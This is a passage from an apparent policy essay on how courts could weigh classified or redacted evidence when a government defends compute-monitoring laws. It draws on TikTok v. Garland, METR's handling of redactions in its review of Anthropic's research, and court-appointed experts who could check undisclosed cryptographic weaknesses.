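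American judges have sometimes avoided relying on secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court relied on the public record and not on the classified evidence that the government had offered to show only to the judges. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased by this. A government defending compute monitoring would be wise to build a public case that could succeed without classified evidence.

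When documents contain business secrets, a court can let only outside lawyers and experts read them, and forbid those readers to share the contents with the company's rivals. In its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A court could require a similar list from anyone who submits a redacted report. The judge would then know which conclusions outsiders could not check, and could read the full version with a technical adviser who works for neither side.

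Even a complete report might not settle the question. METR found that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so a judge who saw only METR's conclusion would not know how close a call it had been. The judge could reasonably accept such a conclusion in support of level 1 but demand the underlying data before allowing anything as intrusive as level 3.

Some details are too dangerous to share even with the lawyers. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms affected by the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December. A court could appoint a cryptographer to reproduce the attack in private and tell the judge whether it works, how much computing power it needs, and how many systems depend on the affected algorithms. The computing power needed would matter most for a monitoring law, because an attack that ran on a laptop would never appear in a cloud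 provider's reports.
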